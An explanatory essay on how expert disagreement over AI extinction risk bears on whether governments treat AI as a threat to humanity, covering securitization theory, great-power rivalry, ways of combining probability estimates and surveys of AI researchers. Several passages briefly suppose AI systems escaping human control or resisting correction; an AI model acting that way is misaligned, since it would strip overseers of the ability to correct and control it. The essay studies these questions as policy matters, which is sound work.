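# Scientific disagreement about AI catastrophic risk and whether governments treat AI as a threat to humanity

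## What it means to treat AI as a threat to humanity

AI researchers publicly disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a society or the world, up to human extinction. The best-known document in the dispute is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several professors at Chinese universities. Leaders of Meta did not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

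In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a public list would create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. But the list does not show how many other experts read the sentence and declined to sign.

Some of those who disagreed said so within days. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, and was the only one of the three who did not sign the Statement. In *Existential Risk?*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng struggled to see "any meaningful risk for our extinction", but expressed great respect for Hinton and Bengio and promised to talk to people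 who took the danger seriously. Bengio's own institute, Mila in Montreal, was also divided. Two of its core members, Lajoie and Sridhar, replied sceptically to the Statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

A government seeking scientific advice about extinction could therefore find eminent researchers to support either answer. Does this disagreement stop governments from treating AI as a threat to humanity, or do they use it as an excuse for decisions they have made on other grounds? Answering that requires a definition of "treating AI as a threat to humanity", and scholars of international relations have a fairly precise one.

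### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the group was responding to a 1990s debate over whether "security", traditionally a military term, should also cover matters such as poverty and the environment.

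Securitization theory breaks the process into parts, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out before applying them to American texts about AI. The securitizing actor is the speaker who claims that something threatens survival. The referent object is what the speaker says is in danger and needs protection, such as a nation or humanity. The audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, such as leaders, legislatures or the public. Exceptional measures are steps outside ordinary politics that the audience's acceptance would make legitimate.

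In the 2023 Statement, the speakers are the signatories, the claim is that AI might cause extinction, and the referent object is humanity. The audience is mostly governments, since nobody else can set a global priority. The Statement names no exceptional measures.

Securitisation theory treats calling something a security threat as a speech act, an utterance that does something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the examples of making a promise and naming a ship. The speaker's claim is only a "securitizing move", and the issue becomes securitized when the audience agrees. Expert dissent (public disagreement by recognised researchers with a claim made by others in their field) could affect whether the audience agrees, because a president or a parliament cannot check a claim about future AI systems directly and has to decide whom to believe.

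People can also be persuaded that something is a threat when it isn't. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that calling an issue securitized means that someone's portrayal of it has persuaded people, and that the portrayal may be false. Serious threats can also fail to be securitized. *Emergency measures*, a 2024 article on the states that led the "war on terror", compares their handling of terrorism with their handling of climate change. Climate change was the more fundamental threat to life, but those states gave terrorism a much more prominent place on their security agendas and left climate change at the margins. A failure to securitize AI would therefore be little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

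Nor does every rule about AI count as securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish three ways for a government to handle a problem:

- Under a threat logic, officials point to a direct danger to survival and claim the right to act in secret or without the usual constraints.
- Under a risk logic, they describe conditions that could lead to harm later, and respond with precautions and safety margins.
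- In normal politics, they trade the problem off against other goods.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and their test results. Drug makers and airlines have similar duties, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place that requirement within normal politics. Securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. A government can therefore pass many AI laws without accepting that AI threatens humanity.

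Threat and risk are harder to separate in practice. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 Statement as a threat text, largely because it mentions extinction and nuclear war together. Yet its signatories used the word "risk" and asked that reducing it be a "priority", which is a mild request by the standards of emergency politics. The label fits the press release better, because there Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

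### Humanity or the nation

Most securitization concerns a particular country or people. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recalled two reasons for this from the school's earlier work: states and similar groups easily cast each other as threats, and a speaker who wants to protect something larger has trouble finding an audience. They proposed the term "macrosecuritization" for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than one state. For AI, that means humanity as a whole. In national securitization, the thing to be protected is one's own state, usually against a rival.

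The two views lead to different AI policies. On the macrosecuritizing view, officials in Washington and Beijing would both fear loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. An accident in a Chinese laboratory would then endanger Americans about as much as one in California, so each government would have a reason to want shared limits. If each side instead mainly fears that the other will build the strongest systems first, any limit on domestic laboratories seems to help the rival, and the natural policy is to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this second pattern in American politics and cites Vice President Vance's warning about "hostile foreign adversaries" at the 2025 Paris AI summit. It argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible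 argument against meaningful regulation".

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both framings in the twenty-five American texts they examined. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress, they found 696 references to China. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the labels in that report and regulation for 3.34%. In Biden's executive order, militarization accounted for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%, but even the executive order treated national security as the thing to protect. The texts that focused on protecting humanity were mainly by scientists, such as the joint statements that the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued from Venice, Beijing and Oxford. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception, since it was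 about protecting the "free world", chiefly from China. These counts are decent evidence of how people in one country wrote about AI, but weak evidence of what moved officials to act.

The measures a government takes against AI's dangers matter as much as whose survival it invokes, so national securitization can sometimes serve humanity's interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes its own developers install safeguards, which would protect foreigners too. Or the United States might force its companies to guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against Chinese theft, which would also keep those models from terrorists. At the other extreme, a state that expected a rival to gain an insurmountable lead might bomb the rival's data centres.

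It is also unclear who speaks for humanity, and to whom. No world government exists to accept the claim that AI threatens humanity, so in practice the audience is the leadership of a few powerful states. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) argues that a security elite could present its own interests as those of the species, and that "humanity" has a bad record as a justification for violence. A government could sincerely object to macrosecuritization on these grounds while accepting everything Hinton and Bengio believe about the technology.

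Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change have so far failed. Hendrycks presented nuclear risk as a case of successful cooperation. Both claims can be true, because states can sign arms-control treaties while still putting their own survival first. An international agreement on AI would therefore not be enough to show that the signatories had accepted AI as a threat to humanity.

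### Four things that "experts disagree" can mean

Critics of the 2023 Statement raised different objections. Some, including LeCun in his remark and Ng in his letter, doubted that the harm is possible at all. Ng said only that he did not see how AI could cause extinction, which is much weaker than arguing that it cannot. If the harm is impossible, exceptional measures to prevent it are unjustified.

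Experts who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about how likely it is. In the largest survey of AI researchers, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that chance.) This disagreement is important to a government only when some credible estimates fall below the level at which it would act and others fall above it. A government that would act on a 5% chance of catastrophe, for example, does not need to settle whether the true figure is 10% or 60%.

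Another question is when AI would become dangerous. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that developers would eventually have to face the danger, but judged general intelligence to be far off and concluded that "plenty of time" remained. Part of the argument was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, which is no longer true of the systems of 2026. Views about timing are unusually likely to become outdated in this way. They also support delay only when combined with an estimate of how long it would take to build institutions that could respond.

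Finally, people who agree on all of this can disagree about what to do. For example, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply dated the same day as the Statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that recent advances had perhaps made it more probable that some future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but they rejected the priority the Statement gave this risk. They argued that people who misuse AI will be able to do comparable damage much sooner than an autonomous system could, and that AI is already doing harm that governments can reduce now. They were also suspicious of the company executives who signed, whose proposed regulations, they said, would "further cement their power". They added that if the signatories really thought extinction was close, the executives among them ought to shut down their data centres at once. The linguist Emily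 Bender, whom Ng cited, made the related complaint that talk of doom distracts from discrimination, surveillance and the theft of data.

Lazar and colleagues should not be grouped with LeCun as "sceptics", because they endorsed the precautionary principle and wanted institutions that could cope with new risks as they appeared. A minister who followed their advice would do quite a lot about AI, whereas following LeCun on extinction would mean doing nothing about that particular danger. So when an official says that "the experts disagree", the implications for policy depend heavily on which experts the official means and what they disagree about.

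### Three hypotheses

Disagreement among experts may block government action. Leaders who hear conflicting advice may not accept that AI threatens humanity, or they may accept it but fail to persuade a doubtful legislature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* takes roughly this view. It compares doubts about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy, but it uses the comparison to motivate its survey and does not test it.

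Another possibility is that governments decide against limits on AI for the sake of industry, growth or military advantage, and use scientific doubt as a pretext because it sounds more respectable.

Scientific disagreement may also matter little compared with rivalry and cost. Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, emphasizes consensus or rivalry among the great powers. On this view, governments would behave much the same way even if every AI researcher agreed.

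The hypotheses lead to different expectations about what governments say, when they act, and how they differ from one another.

| Hypothesis | Reasons governments give | Timing of action | Governments facing the same science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement blocks action | Officials cite scientific doubt in private as well as in public | Action follows a narrowing of the disagreement | They decide alike, unless they listen to different experts |
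| Disagreement is a pretext | Officials cite doubt against measures they dislike and ignore equal doubt about measures they favour | Decisions follow elections, lobbying and costs; if the doubt shrinks, officials find another reason | Those with most to lose from limits cite doubt most |
| Disagreement matters little | Officials talk mainly about rivals, costs and economic gains | Action follows rivals' moves or falling costs, even while scientists still disagree | They differ according to their place in the race and the price of limits |

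Public statements alone will rarely show whether officials are honestly unpersuaded or looking for cover. Brookings observed in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential concerns as "overblown and speculative", and officials would use those words in either case. Private records are better evidence, and so is how the same officials treat uncertainty elsewhere. An official who demands proof of extinction risk before regulating, but spends billions on an equally uncertain forecast of military advantage, seems more likely to be using doubt as a pretext.

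The pretext and irrelevance hypotheses are also similar, since under both the real causes lie outside science. If the experts came to agree, a government would lose a useful excuse under the pretext hypothesis and might find its refusal harder to defend to voters or allies, whereas little would change under the irrelevance hypothesis. Different hypotheses can also be true of different governments, or of the same government at different times.

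Comparing governments is also difficult because they may mean different things by "AI safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words cluster together in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, where the single word *anquan* covers both safety and security, it was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same vocabulary to govern different things, and that rivalry alone cannot explain the divergence. Word associations cannot establish why anyone made a decision. But if Guo and Zhang are even partly right, two governments could read the same warning and respond differently mainly because their institutions treat "AI safety" as different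 problems, rather than because of scientific doubt or the AI race.

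## What theory says about scientific authority and political action

The hypothesis that disagreement blocks action depends on the older idea that governments follow scientists mainly when the scientists agree. Haas (1992) gave this idea its standard form in the introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

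Such a community gains influence when officials are uncertain. An official facing a technical problem can only partly estimate the results of any choice, and success often depends on what other states do. The official needs someone to explain how the process works and what would probably follow from each option, because raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not much help. Specialists who supply that explanation may tell a government what its interests are, or describe the problem so that officials work out those interests for themselves. Their influence can last if they then take posts in ministries and international secretariats. When experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments' policies tend to converge.

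AI researchers are not a single epistemic community in Haas's sense, although the worried researchers might form one by themselves. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have the required expertise, but they disagree about causes (whether very capable systems would escape control) and partly about evidence (how much an argument about systems that nobody has built should count). A divided field can still influence policy, since one camp could win the posts in the ministries while the other kept publishing objections. Dissent can block action only if officials notice it and give it weight.

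Haas accepted that power limits what experts can do. In one of the special issue's case studies, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only on matters far from the main political fights. Haas also suggested a sensible way to measure influence, by comparing one country's policymakers over time and comparing countries with an active expert community to countries without one. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research instead consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists, which are easier to do. A single case, such as Haas's own study of the ozone layer, can show that experts were present and active when a policy changed, but it is much harder to show from one case that the policy would have been different without them.

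One of the 1992 case studies is unusually close to the AI problem because it concerns a catastrophe that had not happened. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders based their expectations on abstract models, which were influential because they were technical and seemed scientific. If Adler is right, experts can influence rival superpowers with theory alone. But arms control let both superpowers keep their arsenals, so it required less of them than halting a technology that each regarded as decisive would.

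### Scientists as speakers

Trine Villumsen Berling brought science into securitization theory in a 2011 article, *Science and Securitization*. Its subtitle lists "objectivation", the authority of the speaker and the mobilization of scientific facts. Objectivation means turning a contestable claim into something people treat as fact. The speaker's authority is the extra credibility a warning has when it comes from a prize-winning scientist rather than a campaigner. Mobilization happens when people other than scientists, such as ministers or lobbyists, use scientific findings in their own claims about security.

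Expert dissent can weaken a claim in each of these ways. While LeCun publicly calls the danger preposterous, the claim that AI could cause extinction remains an opinion that some experts hold. His Turing Award offsets some of the authority that Hinton and Bengio get from theirs, and a minister who opposes regulation can quote him as a respected scientist. Berling's account probably gives the best theoretical support for the view that scientific agreement matters, because it explains how doubt among scientists could reach people who never read their papers.

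Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, objected that accounts of this kind take scientists' authority as given. Allan argued that scientists also create authority by describing a crisis that only their expertise can help avert, and used the rise of climate change as a political issue as evidence. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and that estimate barely changed over the next decade. The scientists' language changed far more. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto warned that the consequences of altering the atmosphere "could be second only to a nuclear war", and stressed changes that nobody could anticipate. By December the UN General Assembly had endorsed the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

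In Allan's reading, the scientists got governments' attention by making the future seem more uncertain, the reverse of the process Haas described. But 1988 was also the year that the United States had its hottest and driest summer since the 1930s and James Hansen, a NASA climate modeller, told the press that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Uncertainty also differs from disagreement. The participants at Toronto jointly declared that the outcome was uncertain and might be terrible, whereas AI researchers contradict one another in public about whether the terrible outcome is possible. The climate case is therefore good evidence that scientists can raise an alarm without agreeing on a precise forecast, but weak evidence that they can do so while eminent colleagues deny the danger. Allan concluded that the alarm produced institutions, but no emergency measures and no strong international action.

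### Rivalry between the great powers

Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis (2023) explains failures to protect humanity without giving scientists a leading role. The thesis, which Sears defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), examines attempts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. Sears argued that treating an issue as a threat to humanity (macrosecuritization) competes with treating it as a threat to the nation (national securitization), and that the great powers decide which wins.

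The thesis's abstract, which appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, names three variables that decide the outcome:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- the power and interests of the domestic groups that make security claims
- what political leaders believe about threats.

Scientific agreement is not on the list. Scientists could still matter through the second variable, as a domestic group with access to leaders, or through the third, by changing what leaders believe. A president who hears conflicting advice about AI and unanimous advice about China might well act on the advice about China. In that case, expert disagreement would increase the influence of rivalry on policy, and it would be harder to distinguish the hypothesis that disagreement blocks action from the hypothesis that it matters little.

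According to *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, Sears also judged that the great powers had agreed to treat nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as existential threats that required extraordinary action. They had reached no such agreement on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that scientific consensus is decisive. Climate scientists reached broad agreement, but the great powers still failed to act on that scale. They did agree on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests, although scientists argued fiercely about it.

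However, the list is short, and other scholars would sort it differently. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also proposed adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an example of great powers agreeing. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count no successes for nuclear weapons or climate change, and find the existing explanations of these failures unconvincing. In addition, "the great powers agreed that this was a threat to humanity" comes close to restating the outcome that Sears wanted to explain. The explanation therefore depends on the three variables, which three case studies can illustrate but not test thoroughly.

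*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which examines why states built nuclear weapons and still have them, builds on Sears but gives disagreement a larger role. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, begins with the disagreement in the 1940s over whether the bomb threatened humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, so much had grown up around the weapons that eliminating them was costly and difficult. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma.

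On this account, a disagreement can do lasting harm even if it later ends, so its timing matters. But the doubters who mattered most were heads of government. Many leading scientists supported control, and they lost. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that disagreement among leaders blocks action than that disagreement among experts does.

The same summary also explains why people might fail to act on a danger they all accept. Nuclear war is unlikely in any given year, so each government can enjoy the benefits of deterrence and leave most of the expected harm to later generations. In surveys during and since the Cold War, many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizeable chance that a nuclear war would kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. For AI, the summary uses an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent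 AI would probably kill everyone. In this image, companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows where it is. Experimenters have studied this kind of uncertainty, called threshold uncertainty, in games where players must cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear states also do not disarm because deterrence has become part of an identity they want to keep. More research on the effects of nuclear war would do little to change that.

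### When more science prolongs the dispute

In the 2004 article *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse*, science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that science produces so many legitimate facts that each side of a dispute can find a set that fits its values. Different disciplines also study different parts of a problem, and their methods often align with different priorities. An apparent lack of knowledge may therefore be a poor fit between several bodies of knowledge, which further research can make worse. Sarewitz advised bringing the conflict over values into the open and settling it politically first, after which science could help people pursue the goals they had chosen.

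Allan describes an American dispute of 1983 that shows the pattern. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences and a team at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both reviewed the science of global warming. The committee relied heavily on the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that people had always adjusted to new climates and who expected rich countries to manage. It concluded that there was too much uncertainty to justify strong action. The EPA team thought that societies could adapt only to changes they saw coming, that unexpected ones might be "catastrophic", and that an early move away from fossil fuels would be cheaper. They called a cost-benefit comparison of prevention and adaptation "little more than guesswork". Both groups accepted that the uncertainty was large, but they disagreed about how well people cope with surprises, which a better climate model would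 not have settled.

Research can even become a source of distrust. *Scientific models versus power politics* examines how security experts think about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many scientists treat the subject as a gap in knowledge that more research could fill, but the security experts saw it as a possible vehicle for disinformation.

Sarewitz's argument fits the dispute between the signatories of the 2023 Statement and Lazar and colleagues quite well, since they disagreed mainly about priorities. It fits the dispute between Hinton and LeCun less well, because whether a highly capable system would resist correction is a question of fact, and experiments on existing systems can provide some evidence about it. The argument also only partly supports the hypothesis that disagreement is a pretext. Officials who have already made up their minds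 can use a divided literature to justify their decision, but officials who believe the experts whose values they share may be sincere.

### Threats, risks and the burden of proof

How much agreement officials need depends partly on what they propose to do. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2012 that much of what people call securitization is really "riskification", which follows a logic of risk rather than threat. Riskification typically leads to a lasting programme to make the thing at risk less vulnerable, rather than an emergency defence against the source of the danger.

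To justify closing AI laboratories by emergency decree, a government has to persuade people that a chain of events leads from those laboratories to catastrophe, a claim LeCun directly denies. If it only wants developers to test their models and report accidents, it needs to show only that companies are releasing powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict. Many researchers who dismiss extinction would accept that. Expert dissent about extinction is a much better reason to reject the decree than to reject the testing rules, and an official who uses it against both is more likely to be using it as a pretext.

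Risk logic has its own dangers. In response to a 2020 article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework for protecting humankind as a whole, Hobson and Corry warned that if governments respond to mere possibilities with the exceptional powers once reserved for direct threats, there is no obvious limit to what they may do. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about technologies that could devastate civilisation. They say its argument leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

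They also doubted Sears's assumption that security follows the same logic whether the thing protected is a state or a species. The modern language of security took shape after 1940 around national sovereignty and then the Cold War, so anyone who applies it to humanity may carry over the habits of national security. Speaking of one endangered humanity also hides the fact that some people create the risks while others are more exposed to them. These objections would still apply if every AI researcher agreed with Hinton, and would arguably become more pressing, because fewer people would have the standing to question an emergency measure.

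Other scholars question whether warnings of catastrophe move people at all. Fagan (2023), in *The Paradox of Anthropocene Inaction*, attributes societies' failure to act on environmental collapse to a diffuse way of governing that takes the politics out of such problems and makes it harder for people to mobilise. The more common explanation is that nobody has securitized environmental collapse well enough, which would make more persuasive warnings the remedy.

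### Whether disagreement justifies doing nothing

Whether expert disagreement holds governments back is a separate question from whether it should. The best-known case against relying on experts' probability estimates is a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who had joined Lazar in a critical reply to the 2023 Statement, and Sayash Kapoor, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, by using a well-tested model, or by personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids in the first two ways. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so forecasters must rely on judgement, which nobody can check for an event that happens once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine, which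 a hunch does not provide. They favoured policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This is a strong argument against writing "5%" into a law but a weaker one against burdensome precautions, because an estimate can be unreliable without the risk being low. Requiring a measure to be useful even if the danger is negligible rules out every measure that is justified only if the danger is real. For those measures, the test has the same effect as assuming that the risk is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that restrictions on AI could increase the danger, but that forecast is about the same unprecedented situation and is no easier to check.

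Bengio reached the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty. In *Reasoning through Arguments against Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2024), he rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. He argued that many AI researchers give probabilities that are not tiny, and that the loss need not be infinite to justify effort to prevent it. On this precautionary view, when nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe and the harm would be irreversible, society should act without waiting for experts to agree.

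But precaution can also do harm. Slowing AI could delay new medicines, and a country that holds back alone may lose ground to a less careful one. Advice to be careful is therefore poor guidance until someone specifies the danger. The central question is who carries the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would restrict AI, whereas Bengio places it on those who would build systems they cannot show to be safe.

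Neither position resolves a further problem with the probability estimates. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it, unlike that of an asteroid strike, which governments cannot change until they are able to deflect asteroids. An expert who says 5% may be assuming strict regulation or none, and may not say which. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would change the probability, which a single estimate does not show.

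### Combining the experts' estimates

Suppose nevertheless that a government asks three equally large groups of experts for the probability of catastrophe, and they answer 0.1%, 5% and 20%. These are invented figures. The obvious way to combine them is the plain average:

(0.1% + 5% + 20%) / 3 ≈ 8.4%

Another method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three answers become odds of about 0.0010, 0.0526 and 0.25. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.0236, which converts back to a probability of 0.0236 / 1.0236, or about 2.3%.

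Both results are well above zero, so the disagreement gives the government no reason to ignore the danger. But the first is almost four times the second. A government that would act on any risk above 1% should act in either case. One that would act only on a risk above 5% should act if its statisticians use the plain average, but not if they use the geometric mean.

Both rules can be justified. The plain average is right if one of the groups has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that group. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If a new experiment doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean gives the same result whether the groups update before the government combines their answers or the government combines them first and then updates. The plain average gives about 14.4% if the groups update first and 15.4% if the government combines first.

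The two rules also treat confident dissenters very differently. The table shows what happens if the most sceptical group lowers its estimate from 0.1% to 0.001% while the other groups keep theirs the same.

| Rule | Sceptics say 0.1% | Sceptics say 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 0.5% |

The plain average hardly changes, because it cannot fall below a third of the sum of the other two groups' estimates. The geometric mean falls by more than three quarters. If the sceptics' estimate were exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, whatever the other groups believed.

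This arithmetic doesn't show whose estimates deserve weight. Giving each group a third of the weight was an assumption. If the sceptical group gets 80% and the others 10% each, the plain average is about 2.6%. If the most worried group gets the 80%, it is about 16.5%. That gap is bigger than the one between the two rules. Choosing between those weights would require knowing how well each group understands the question, which the three answers don't show, and no group has a record of predicting extinctions. People who already fear AI may be more likely to study its dangers, which would raise the specialists' estimates. People who build AI for a living may have reasons to think it safe. And if the groups that said 5% and 20% both relied on the same few arguments, their estimates are not really independent.

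## Surveys of what AI experts believe

AI experts' real estimates vary at least as much as the invented figures of 0.1%, 5% and 20%. Some of the variation is disagreement, but much of it comes from researchers asking different people different questions.

Some of the newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the survey round of May and June 2026. In that round, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

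Panellists gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give very different overall figures, because one of them expects faster progress. The estimates also include guesses about what governments will do. Panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

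Estimates were far higher when the institute asked about a much less severe outcome, in which AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also used a fairly low bar. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 participants rated 24 risks, and each gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise. The participants thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% if companies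 and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

Those numbers look far more alarming than LEAP's, but this study's definition of "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A newspaper could accurately report either set of numbers as the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, because the definitions of catastrophe differ.

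Both of these are panels of volunteers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view of the profession, based on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The University College London team did the fieldwork in summer 2024, according to its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. The most common concern was misinformation, at 77%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers, "Our survey suggests not".

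That conclusion doesn't follow from the balance of benefits and risks, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a 5% chance of killing everyone. An earlier survey showed that many AI researchers hold roughly this view.

### The older surveys

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 took part (a 15% response rate). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes (the survey's example was human extinction).

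The survey also asked about extinction more directly, and randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the question:

- how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome
- the first question again, with a limit of 100 years.

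The median answer was 5% to the first and third versions and 10% to the second. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The means were well above the medians. For the version with the 100-year limit, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%, with individual answers from effectively zero to near certainty. A minority of very worried researchers pulled the mean up.

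The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over several months, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. Neither group persuaded the other much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median was wide, from about 0.5% to 10%.

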